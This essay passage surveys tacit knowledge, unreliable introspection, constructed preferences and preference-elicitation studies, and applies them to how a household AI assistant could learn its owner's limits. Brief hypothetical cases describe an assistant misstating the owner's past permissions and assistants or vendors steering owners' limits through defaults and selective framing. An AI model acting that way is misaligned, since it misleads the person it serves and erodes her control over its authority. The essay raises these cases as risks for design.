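The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard examples are skills. Polanyi (1962) explained in *Tacit Knowing* that a cyclist may have no idea how he keeps his balance, or a completely wrong idea, and still stay upright. In some sense he must know which movements to make, since he makes them.

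Polanyi explained this by distinguishing between attending to something and being aware of it only by relying on it. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on many small muscular adjustments. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the face and relies on features she could not list, and any description she gave would probably fit millions of other people. Polanyi thought doctors recognise diseases in the same way, which is why they can't learn diagnosis from textbooks alone. Attending to the details can spoil the performance, as when a batsman looks at his bat instead of the ball.

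People also seem to rely on tacit knowledge when they judge whether an assistant should have asked first. The owner focuses on the request as a whole while relying on who sent it, how it is worded, the amount of money involved and how busy her week is. She can give her verdict more easily than she can list the details she relied on.

However, people who cannot tell what they know may later be able to tell some of it with help. Polanyi cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. People came to expect the shock when those syllables appeared, but named the wrong ones when questioned. Once someone had pointed out the right syllables, people could observe them without difficulty. Researchers who study movement can likewise identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, although a learner who has mastered each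 part still has to learn to combine them.

### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had already reached a related conclusion in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1946), which distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. He rejected the view that people act intelligently only when they first consider a rule and then apply it. Ryle pointed out that a good chess player could teach a bad one every maxim he can think of. The pupil might recite them all correctly and still play badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to use it.

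Acting intelligently cannot always require considering a rule first. People can consider rules badly, by picking the wrong one or misapplying the right one. If doing it well required considering another rule about choosing and applying rules, that rule would require yet another, and no intelligent act could ever begin. People do act intelligently, so at some point they must apply a rule well without consulting another.

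The owner would meet the same regress if she tried to write complete instructions. Suppose she begins with "Ask me before spending more than £100, unless it's urgent." Then the boiler fails one January evening while she is on a flight, and an engineer offers to repair it that night for £180. She could add that a purchase is urgent if waiting until morning would do serious harm. But a cold flat might be only a nuisance if it is empty and dangerous if her elderly father is staying there. Each addition settles some cases but introduces another term, such as "serious harm", that somebody has to decide how to apply.

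The argument doesn't show that know-how can't be described. Ryle held that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. He gave the example of Mrs Beeton, who drew the principles in her recipes from the practice of people who could already cook. He saw written rules mainly as aids for learners.

The regress therefore concerns the reader of a rule at least as much as its author. "Simmer until tender" is enough for someone who can cook, and "ask unless it's urgent" may be enough for an assistant with a good sense of urgency. The better the assistant's judgement, the less the owner has to state, but she can't replace that judgement with more instructions. The assistant may apply a different idea of urgency from hers, and neither of them may notice until it causes a problem.

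### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, based on why people may be unable to state it.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words if somebody made the effort. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason". People may leave it unsaid because they are keeping a secret or don't realise what the other person needs to know. Collins first met it in the early 1970s while studying how scientists learned to build a new kind of laser. They could learn some things only by dealing with someone who had built one, and much of that knowledge was relational.

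The owner of the household assistant might be looking for a new job without having told anyone. She would want the assistant to ask before it declines a call from one recruiter, though it may decline all the others. She could explain this in a sentence, but she would first have to realise that the assistant needs to know, and telling it would mean giving up some privacy. Collins adds that people can make such knowledge explicit a bit at a time, which suggests that she'll never be sure she has told the assistant everything it needs.

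Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. A trainee surgeon might feel more resistance under her scalpel than she expected and stop to call a senior colleague. She can't say how much resistance is too much, and a figure in newtons wouldn't help, because she can't measure force by touch. Collins thinks that science could explain such knowledge in principle. Researchers could fit sensors to the instruments, record when experienced surgeons stop, and work out a threshold. That would take equipment and many operations, and the threshold would be more useful to a machine than to a trainee. Handling mail and bank accounts takes little of this knowledge, though a human secretary who can hear through a door that it's a bad time to interrupt may rely on something like it.

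Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society. Suppose the assistant declines most Saturday invitations without asking, and then the owner's new manager invites her to his Saturday wedding. The assistant must ask before declining this one, because people share an understanding of what weddings mean and what they owe their managers. That understanding differs between countries and workplaces, and it changes over time. According to *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Taber's (2013) review of Collins's book, Collins locates this knowledge in society itself and regards individuals as parasites on it.

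Collins believes that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning by gradual steps from what we know now. He doesn't rule out a breakthrough. Anyone can write down a single custom, such as "always ask about weddings", but a full list would have no end and parts of it would always be out of date. But language models, which came after his book, have picked up a good deal about weddings and managers from text that nobody wrote as instructions for them. The owner may therefore not have to state this knowledge, even though it still isn't explicit.

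The three kinds usually occur together. Collins concludes that machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, which is collective knowledge. The owner's decision about the recruiter also involves more than one kind. She could share the secret that she is looking for a job, but the assistant would still need a sense of custom to see that it shouldn't mention the recruiter's call in a diary her colleagues can read.

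If an assistant already knows the customs, its owner mainly has to explain where she departs from them. For example, she and her brother may have agreed never to exchange presents, so she wants the assistant to ask before buying him one. Much of what the assistant doesn't know may therefore be about her relationships, and easy to state once someone thinks of it.

### The pessimistic argument

These ideas suggest an argument that questioning people about their limits is bound to fail:

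1. Judging when an agent should consult one rests on tacit knowledge.
2. Questions reach only what a person can state.
3. Therefore questions cannot capture delegated latitude.

The conclusion follows only if the judgement rests entirely on knowledge that people can't state. It doesn't, since the owner can state her rule about savings in a few words. Relational knowledge weakens the premise further, because people may need only a good question to put it into words. If the judgement rests partly on knowledge that people can't state, asking questions will reveal only part of the latitude a person wants to give.

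Philosophers have also attacked the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) compares knowing how to do something with knowing where to find something. A person who knows where to find a coin knows, of some place, that she can find one there. On their account, a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows, of some way of riding, that it is a way for her to ride. She must grasp this fact in a practical way, but it is still a fact. Knowing when to consult someone would similarly mean knowing, of a particular occasion, that it is one for asking. Snowdon's *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a much later paper with the same title as Ryle's, also questions whether there are two types of knowledge.

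Stanley and Williamson answer Ryle's regress argument by saying that people can act on knowledge without first considering it. For example, someone who knows that turning a doorknob opens the door simply turns it. Ryle's defenders think this misses his point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* argues that critics beg the question if they explain intelligent action by mental states in which a person grasps propositions, since Ryle disputed that whole way of explaining it. Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that his regress argument has a broader target than Stanley appears to recognise.

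The designer of an assistant probably doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if Stanley and Williamson are right that what the owner knows is a fact, she may be able to express it only by pointing at a case and saying "this is one to ask me about". Her knowledge would be no easier to put into a general rule.

A more serious weakness in the premise about questions is that people can often classify cases by a rule they can't state. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) describes an experiment in which patterns signalled whether a player would win on a wheel of fortune. One boy had learned to predict the results correctly, but when the experimenters asked how winning patterns differed from losing ones, he said he didn't know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that didn't match the actual signals.

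The owner may be unable to write down the latitude function *L* but still be able to give its value for a particular case. An assistant can show her the case and ask whether she'd want it to act alone. If ten yes-or-no circumstances matter, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations in each domain, and with thirty there are more than a billion. The assistant can ask about only a few of these cases, so it has to infer her answers to the rest. Inferring them is manageable if the function is simple. For example, if each of the ten circumstances raises or lowers her limit by a fixed amount, eleven numbers describe the function. It's much harder if the circumstances interact, as when a high price matters only if the seller is unfamiliar.

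A person's verdicts may also depend on how the assistant presents the case. Polanyi describes how British police used a file of 550 facial features to help witnesses. The witness chose the eyes, lips and chin closest to those he remembered, and so conveyed more than he could have described. But the resulting picture was only one clue among others, and even a photograph might not be enough. The spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised the man only when he saw a film of him walking. Similarly, an owner who reads "an invitation from a former colleague, Saturday evening" may lack the details that would have decided her answer, such as the awkward wording of the letter.

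Not every gap between what people do and what they say reveals hidden knowledge. Ericsson and Simon discuss a study in which people sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted 71.8 per cent of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4 per cent of trials. Guessing can explain this difference. If people know the answer on a share *k* of trials and guess on the rest, they will be right on *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of all trials. Setting this equal to 0.718 gives *k* = 0.436, which is slightly less than the share of trials on which they stated the rule. An assistant would have to rule out luck in the same way before concluding that its owner has a limit she can't express.

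### The reasons people give

Asking the owner to explain her verdicts may reduce the number of cases needed, but only if her explanations are correct. For example, if she stops a £90 order for a printer and correctly says it costs too much, the assistant learns something about every other purchase at that price.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that the reasons people give for their own choices are often wrong. In one study, interviewers claiming to run a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when asked directly whether it might have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

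People also named causes that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions omitted a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. When students who hadn't read it saw it afterwards, they predicted almost the same effect. This suggests that both groups relied on a shared theory about what moves readers, and that those who had read the description weren't observing their own reactions.

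Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people report a cause accurately when it is noticeable and seems a plausible reason for what they did. Price is both, so the owner will tend to mention it whether or not it influenced her. If she blames the price of the printer when the unfamiliar shop was what bothered her, the assistant will learn the wrong lesson. It will check with her about a £90 order from a shop she has used for years, but place a £60 order with a dubious shop without asking.

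The stockings study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson admitted that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, objected that the interviewers may have asked about the wrong thing. If people compared the pairs from left to right, the order of comparison may have influenced their choice, and position may only have been correlated with that order. They could then have been right to deny that position mattered. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same study, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might report that process correctly without knowing what caused the decision.

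Ericsson and Simon replied with a theory of when people's reports are reliable. They proposed that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, and can still report it shortly afterwards. People have to infer an answer when they are asked about something they never attended to. In many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, researchers had asked for this kind of information. Some asked participants why they had behaved differently from people in another group, which participants could not remember because they had never made the comparison. Others asked too late, or asked for a general account of many separate decisions.

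With better questions, what people say can closely match what they do. In a follow-up to the card-sorting study, people put the card where their stated rule implied on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is close to the best case, because the rules were simple and people stated them while they worked, so it is a poor guide to how well the owner could explain at the end of the month why she refuses some purchases. Frequent decisions may be especially hard to explain, because Ericsson and Simon found that people report less about a process once repetition has made it automatic.

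Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to hers in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They asked people to choose between options that, like rental homes, differed in several respects, and then to report how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with computational models of the actual choices. Accuracy varied substantially from person to person, but across five studies participants were often highly accurate, and more so than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. These results make it hard to be as pessimistic about ordinary choices as many readers of the stockings study were, though an assistant can't assume that its own owner is one of the accurate people.

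Both sides accept that people usually know their own evaluations and plans. The owner can therefore report reliably that she wanted to be asked about the printer, even if she is wrong about why. The assistant should ask for her reasons immediately, ask only about that order, and then check her reasons against other cases. If she says the price was the reason, it can ask whether she would have wanted to hear about the same printer from her usual shop. Ericsson and Simon warn that hypothetical questions can't retrieve a memory of how someone decided, because the imagined decision never happened. But this question asks for a new judgment, which she can make by considering the new case.

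### What the experts left out

Engineers ran into these problems when they built expert systems, programs of the 1970s and 1980s that reasoned with rules drawn largely from specialists. An engineer would interview a doctor or geologist, write down rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and test the program on examples. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in building these systems. Specialists who made good decisions every day found it slow and difficult to explain how they made them.

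MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections, used several hundred rules. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside specialists rated its treatments for meningitis at least as highly as those of Stanford's doctors. Questioning experts had captured a good deal of their judgement, which counts against the strong form of the pessimistic argument.

But MYCIN could fail badly outside the cases its builders had in mind. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before that, because cholera kills by draining the body of fluid. MYCIN's rules did not include this fact, which every doctor knows.

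William Clancey (1983), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, examined a different omission, the reasons behind rules. One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. The rule didn't include the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to make an exception, since stained teeth matter little if no other drug will save the child. A program with only the rule can't recognize that exception.

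The owner's £100 limit has both faults. Suppose an email that appears to come from her manager asks for twenty gift cards at £45 each, in separate orders. Each order is below the limit, so the assistant buys them all. She never mentioned fraud because it seemed too obvious, and she didn't explain that the limit was meant to protect her from large losses. If the assistant had known that reason, it could at least have added up the orders. She might also have wanted it to exceed the limit sometimes, for instance to pay a £110 bill that would rise to £300 at midnight.

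Specialists found it easier to correct a program than to instruct it from scratch. Randall Davis, also at Stanford, built a program called TEIRESIAS that let a doctor who disagreed with MYCIN's advice trace the rules behind it and then change one or add another. A doctor who had never thought to mention some condition could often supply it after seeing the program get a case wrong. Later researchers developed interview techniques that make use of this. The household assistant could learn from being corrected after it misfiles a newsletter, but emptying the savings account would do far too much harm, so for the riskiest decisions it would have to show her imaginary mistakes instead of making real ones.

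The comparison with doctors is limited because a doctor who spotted a missing rule was usually drawing on medicine she already knew. When the assistant shows its owner a kind of request she has never considered, she may have no view about it until she has to answer.

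## Preferences that are formed by the question

If an owner says "I'm not sure" when her assistant asks about a limit, there are three possible reasons.

She may have a limit that she has never put into words. In that case, she already wanted to hear about her old tutor's dinner invitation, and a good question would only reveal that preference.

A person may form a limit on what an assistant can do while answering a question about it. Suppose the assistant asks whether it may threaten to cancel her broadband to get a lower price. She has never thought about this, but after a minute she decides that it may, as long as it doesn't invent a rival offer, and she sticks to that from then on. Psychologists call this a constructed preference because it didn't exist before the question.

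Or she may have no settled preference. When the assistant asks whether it may accept invitations from a neighbour she half likes, she says yes on Monday and no on Thursday. Each answer seems right to her at the time, and thinking harder doesn't make her answers consistent.

The function *L* has a value for the tutor's invitation, though she can't explain it, and gets a value for the broadband threat when she answers. It has only a range for the neighbour's invitations, from "ask and then act" to "act and report". An assistant that treats the neighbour's invitations like the tutor's will keep looking for a single limit that doesn't exist.

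### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Much of the evidence that people construct preferences comes from experiments in which two ways of asking produce conflicting answers. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets with roughly equal expected value. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

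Someone with a single value in mind for each bet should put the higher price on the bet she chose. But 73 per cent of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Carelessness can't explain this, because careless students would also have made the opposite mistake. Students chose the safe bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 per cent of cases, and did the reverse in only 3.1 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tried a model in which every student had one true preference and sometimes misreported it, but it could not produce these figures, whatever share of students truly preferred the safe bet.

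Money and practice didn't remove the effect. Fourteen students saw each bet three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played for real winnings on a roulette wheel. Eleven of them still reversed their preferences at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and then adjusting it too little for the odds. Choosing has no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

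Answers to questions about an assistant's limits could conflict in the same way. An owner comparing two purchases might rather let the assistant buy £150 of her usual printer supplies than a £90 jacket. If it asks for a spending limit in each category, she might say £100 for stationery and £120 for clothes, because she is thinking of what such things cost. The assistant would then check with her about the printer supplies but buy the jacket without asking. This is only an analogy, since the experiments were about bets.

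A less radical explanation of the reversals is that people may have a stable preference, which shows in their choices but is distorted when they are asked to name a price. If so, the reversals are a reason to ask better questions, not evidence that people have no stable preference.

### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

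The students might not have known what keyboards were worth, so the next experiments used something that people could fully sample beforehand. In one, 132 people listened to an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later named the payment they would need, the 10-cent group asked for about 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for about 60. Both groups wanted more for longer noises, but their prices did not converge over nine rounds of listening and pricing. In another experiment, people were given three different starting figures in turn, and the first influenced their final price more than the last did.

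Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable values. An arbitrary figure suggested to them may decide their answer if it falls inside that range, and that answer then becomes a precedent for later ones.

The owner might find it absurd for her assistant to ask about a £5 purchase and outrageous for it to spend £500 without asking, but have no view about anything between £40 and £200. If the default limit on the set-up screen is £150, she may accept it. She might then give sensible, consistent answers, allowing a little more for train tickets and a little less for unfamiliar shops. A model fitted to those answers could predict her held-out decisions very well, even though the designer who chose the default had set the overall level. Her consistency is therefore poor evidence that she had a limit before anyone asked.

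In these experiments, a starting figure changed how much money people wanted for hearing the noise, but not where they ranked it among annoyances such as just missing a bus. The owner may likewise be certain that she would sooner let the assistant buy tea than a jacket, and a jacket than shares. But the assistant has to learn at what point it should start asking, and her view on that is easier to change.

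### Accepting an answer one never gave

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, 15 times. In three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of 354 such trials, and in no more than 26 per cent by any measure. Some justified the choice by features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

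If choice blindness also occurs with the limits people set for an AI agent, a person whose assistant wrongly tells her "you said I could buy presents without asking" may give reasons for a permission she never gave. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, reported a detection rate of 16.9 per cent and found that people's preferences also moved towards the choice they were led to believe they had made. The shift was present minutes later, but not after days or weeks.

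People may notice more than they report, however. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computerised version with colour photographs and 41 participants. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the experimenters later explained the trick, participants identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention, which is a sign of surprise. Of the ten people who had never objected, nine said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

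Another 23 participants, who saw black-and-white faces, later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to at the time. They probably noticed more than that, because they identified only 53 per cent of the swaps they had objected to aloud. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews ruled out fear of speaking up in the original study. Grassi and colleagues accept that their results may not fully apply to a card trick, where people have less reason to suspect a computer error.

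Both interpretations give the assistant reason to be careful. An owner who doesn't object to a false account of her limits may have failed to notice, or may have noticed and assumed the mistake was hers. Choice blindness also seems weaker when people care about the choice. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. The owner would surely protest if the assistant claimed she had let it move her savings.

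### Do people discover what they want?

The economist Charles Plott offered a different account, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real consequences to find out what they are, and that inconsistent answers come from people who are new to a task. Plott knew the contrary evidence well, since he and David Grether had brought preference reversals to economists' attention in 1979.

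The two accounts predict different effects of experience. If people discover their preferences, groups that start from different figures should converge on the same value as they gain experience, but if people construct them, each group should settle near its starting point.

Ariely and colleagues came close to testing this with an auction in which 53 students, in groups of six to eight, bid to be paid for hearing the noise. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of $1. Bids within each group grew more alike over nine rounds, which looks like learning, but the bids of the 10-cent groups did not converge with those of the $1 groups. On average, the 10-cent groups earned 8 cents per noise and the $1 groups earned 59 cents.

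A defender of Plott could reply that 25 minutes of unpleasant noise is too short a trial, since an owner lives with her limits for months. She will raise a limit that brings her forty questions a day, and lower one that costs her £150 on a bad coat. The shifts in the Singapore experiment were also short-lived, which fits the idea that people return to an underlying preference, though they may simply have forgotten what they were told.

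Researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning new owners different suggested limits and tracking the limits they set over months of real use. If those limits converged, the result would support Plott's account. If they stayed apart even among owners who had often experienced the consequences, construction would be the better explanation. The answer may well differ between buying groceries, where feedback comes weekly, and buying a house, which most people do only a few times.

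### Agents that help people form preferences

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents should help people construct preferences and not just ask for them. A shopper who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the ridges on a boot's sole, can't answer a question about it. They divide the features of a product into three types:

- search features, such as price, which a question is enough to settle
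- experience features, which people can judge only after seeing examples
- credence features, which people can judge only after an explanation.

An assistant's limits could be divided the same way. The owner can name a spending cap when asked. She would probably need to read a few drafts before deciding whether the assistant may write to friends in her name. Before deciding whether it may set up recurring card payments, she might need to learn that some let a company change the amount it charges.

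In one study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features. Everyone asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They then stated a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation. The study didn't measure whether they still held those preferences later.

Saracay and colleagues then built a benchmark called CoShop, in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the target item, which a real customer bought or rated highly. A language model plays the shopper, who is aware of only a few preferences at first and becomes aware of others when the agent asks, shows or explains the right thing. The table gives success rates in per cent for 100 simulated shoppers in each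 domain.

| Model | Fashion | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 46 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37 | 35 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33 | 15 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 23 | 8 |

The paper's headline figure, a maximum of 56 per cent for any agent, is therefore one model's score on fashion alone, and newer models may do better. Searching wasn't the main difficulty, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 94.3 per cent when given all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6 per cent when it had to learn them through conversation. None of the models volunteered explanations of technical features. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example items with complete ones, its average rose from 36 to 46 per cent.

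Despite the paper's title, CoShop is closer to Plott's account than to construction. The target item fixes every preference in advance, so the shopper can become aware of its preferences, but no agent can change them. A high score would show that an agent is good at helping people find out what they want, but not that it avoids steering them. *AcCoRD* (2026), a later shopping benchmark, includes "triggered" preferences for niche options that a shopper would be unlikely to think of alone, but it also derives the preferences from an existing product.

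### Asking twice

An assistant can look for signs that its questions are shaping its owner's preferences by asking her about the same borderline case in two wordings, some days apart so that she is less likely to repeat her first answer from memory. One week it might ask, "If I found the same car insurance for £40 less from a company you haven't used, could I switch without asking?" The next week it might ask, "Should I check with you before cancelling your car insurance and replacing it with the same cover from a company you haven't used, for £40 less?" The facts are identical, but the first version leads with the saving and the second with the cancellation.

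Asking her about one case twice isn't enough to show that she has a view, because she would agree with herself half the time if she answered yes or no at random. Over ten cases, random answers would match on nine or more only about 1 per cent of the time (11/1,024). The comparison also has to allow for her general habits. If she says "ask me" to 80 per cent of questions whatever the case, her two answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

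Agreement well above that level suggests that her limits don't depend on these wordings. It can't show that she had them before the first question, because she may have formed them while answering it and then kept to them, as she did with the broadband company. To find out, a researcher could give half of a large group of owners one wording first and half the other, then ask everyone an identical question a week later. If the two halves still gave different answers, the first question would have influenced the limit.

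Disagreement between her answers may mean that she has no settled view, that one wording left out a detail she tacitly relies on, or that she changed her mind after hearing that the insurer refused a friend's claim. Repeating some cases in exactly the same words would test the second explanation. If she contradicts herself just as often on those, the change in wording isn't the cause.

### Help and steering

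When the answers conflict, the assistant could show her both and ask which she stands by. That may settle the matter, but the assistant would then have helped form her limit.

There is a good case for calling this help. A question put to someone without a view can't be perfectly neutral, because it has to be worded somehow and has to mention some facts before others. If the assistant doesn't explain how recurring payments work, the user will still set a limit, but without understanding them. People pay solicitors and doctors largely to help them form views on matters they have never considered, and few would prefer a solicitor who only read out the options.

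One reason to call this steering is that the questioner may benefit from the answer. A company that sells an assistant may earn more if owners let it do more, and the company can test which suggested limit leads people to allow the most. The owner would sincerely agree to £150 and defend it afterwards, so neither she nor an auditor could tell from her answers that another screen would have led her to choose £60. The company could truthfully say that she chose the limit herself. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005), in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, dispute the assumption that people know their own tastes. Their title refers to Mark Twain's hero, who presents whitewashing a fence as a privilege and gets his friends to trade him their belongings for a turn.

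How an assistant influences its owner's answer matters more than whether it does. A fact about recurring payments gives her a reason she can check and reject, which a number already filled in does not. An assistant can also steer her with true statements, by mentioning the £40 saving and leaving out the insurer's poor record on claims. A stricter test is whether she would keep her limit after learning how the assistant had worded the question and what she might have said to a different one. The first question about a new kind of decision deserves the most care, because later answers tend to follow it.

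Even that test can fail, because pressure can also produce agreement. After the roulette experiment, the experimenter interviewed the eleven students who had reversed their preferences and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three more gave way only when he showed them how he could win their points by repeatedly trading bets with them at their own prices. Two refused and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings. Showing people what they could lose by their answers seems helpful, but the experimenter's comments also became more directive the longer a student held out. By the end, it would have been hard to tell whether a student had been convinced or just wanted to leave. An assistant would do better to point out an inconsistency once, explain what the person might lose by it, and let her keep it if she wants to.

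## Asking people for their boundaries

An assistant that has ten minutes with its owner could ask her open questions, show her concrete cases and record her verdicts, or have her write rules. The method affects what the assistant learns, because she can describe some of her limits once someone raises the subject, recognise others only when she sees a concrete case, and will form a few while answering.

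### Interviews

Open questions are best for learning facts about a user's life that no designer could foresee. A standard set of cases won't include the recruiter she is secretly talking to, but she may well mention him if the assistant asks whose calls it should never decline. Somebody has to think of that question, though, and few people would pay a skilled interviewer to set up a household assistant.

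Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave the interviewer's job to GPT-4. They call the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. The model writes its own questions instead of taking them from a list, and each question depends on the answers so far. The test had five steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and writes the most informative question it can.
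2. The person answers in her own words, and the two continue for five minutes.
3. GPT-4 reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability that she will say yes to a new case.
4. She judges the same case independently.
5. The researchers score the estimate by the probability it gave to her actual answer. If GPT-4 said 0.8, it scores 0.8 when she says yes and 0.2 when she says no.

They then subtracted the score GPT-4 got without any conversation. They measured this gain after every minute, so a method that reached a score early got more credit than one that reached the same score late.

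The 388 participants each dealt with one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is moral to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. The subjects had 16, 28 and 54 held-out cases, respectively. Some participants answered open-ended questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples that GPT-4 had invented. For comparison, another group spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. For articles only, two more groups labelled real articles, either picked at random or chosen to cover a range of topics.

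Open-ended questions did better than all these comparison methods on the tasks about articles and email addresses, and about as well as the written paragraph on the task about stealing bread. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing. But the advantage was modest. In the 2023 preprint of the same paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues reported that GATE beat the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons on the final score, and in seven of ten when speed counted. The interviews seem to gather most of their useful information early on.

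For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information. The difference may be noise, but some participants had described preferences they didn't hold. One wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An owner could make the same mistake by writing "never reply to strangers" and then expecting the assistant to confirm a time with a new plumber.

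Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's preferences by comparing how many people said yes to each test case after an interview with how many did after writing a paragraph. They found no clear difference. This is only partly reassuring, because individual changes in opposite directions would cancel out in such a comparison, and writing a paragraph can also lead people to form a view.

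GPT-4 had no special training as an interviewer. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) trained a much smaller model, Gemma 7B, to ask the questions. They took complete profiles of film viewers and had a larger model order the facts in each from general, such as favourite genres, to specific, such as a liking for silly humour. They then deleted the facts one at a time, starting with the most specific, and paired each incomplete profile with a question that would recover the missing fact. Gemma learned to produce the question from the incomplete profile. Given an empty profile, it asks about genres first, then directors, and later details such as special effects.

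The researchers compared the original profile with the one Gemma had pieced together after up to ten questions. Training raised the score from 0.40 to 0.68 on ROUGE, a measure of overlap in wording, and from 0.28 to 0.49 on BLEU, a similar measure.

A second language model played the user and looked up each answer in the complete profile. A simulated user like this has no tacit knowledge, and its preferences are fixed before the conversation starts. In their preprint, Li and colleagues found that language models could stand in for people on questions about articles and email addresses but not about the morality of stealing bread. Limits on an agent may be closer to the moral question. Asking general questions before specific ones may not work for these limits either. An assistant that begins with "How do you feel about my spending your money?" will probably be told "be careful", which doesn't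 establish how much it may spend without asking.

### Verdicts on cases

Suppose the owner misses a meeting because of a hospital appointment, and the assistant has to explain her absence. It could write that she is unavailable, that she has a medical appointment, or that she is having a scan at a particular clinic. She would find it easier to cross out the versions that go too far than to define how much detail is too much.

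Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *It's My Agent, Not Me*, used this kind of judgement to study privacy. They define a personal privacy boundary as the point at which a disclosure becomes unacceptable to a particular person. People often reveal these boundaries through their decisions without stating them as rules, and collecting free-form descriptions from many people takes a lot of work. An earlier project that helped users write privacy rules struggled, mainly because users had little awareness of privacy and because it was hard to find scenarios with risks they could easily see. Guo and colleagues therefore had people distinguish between ready-made messages.

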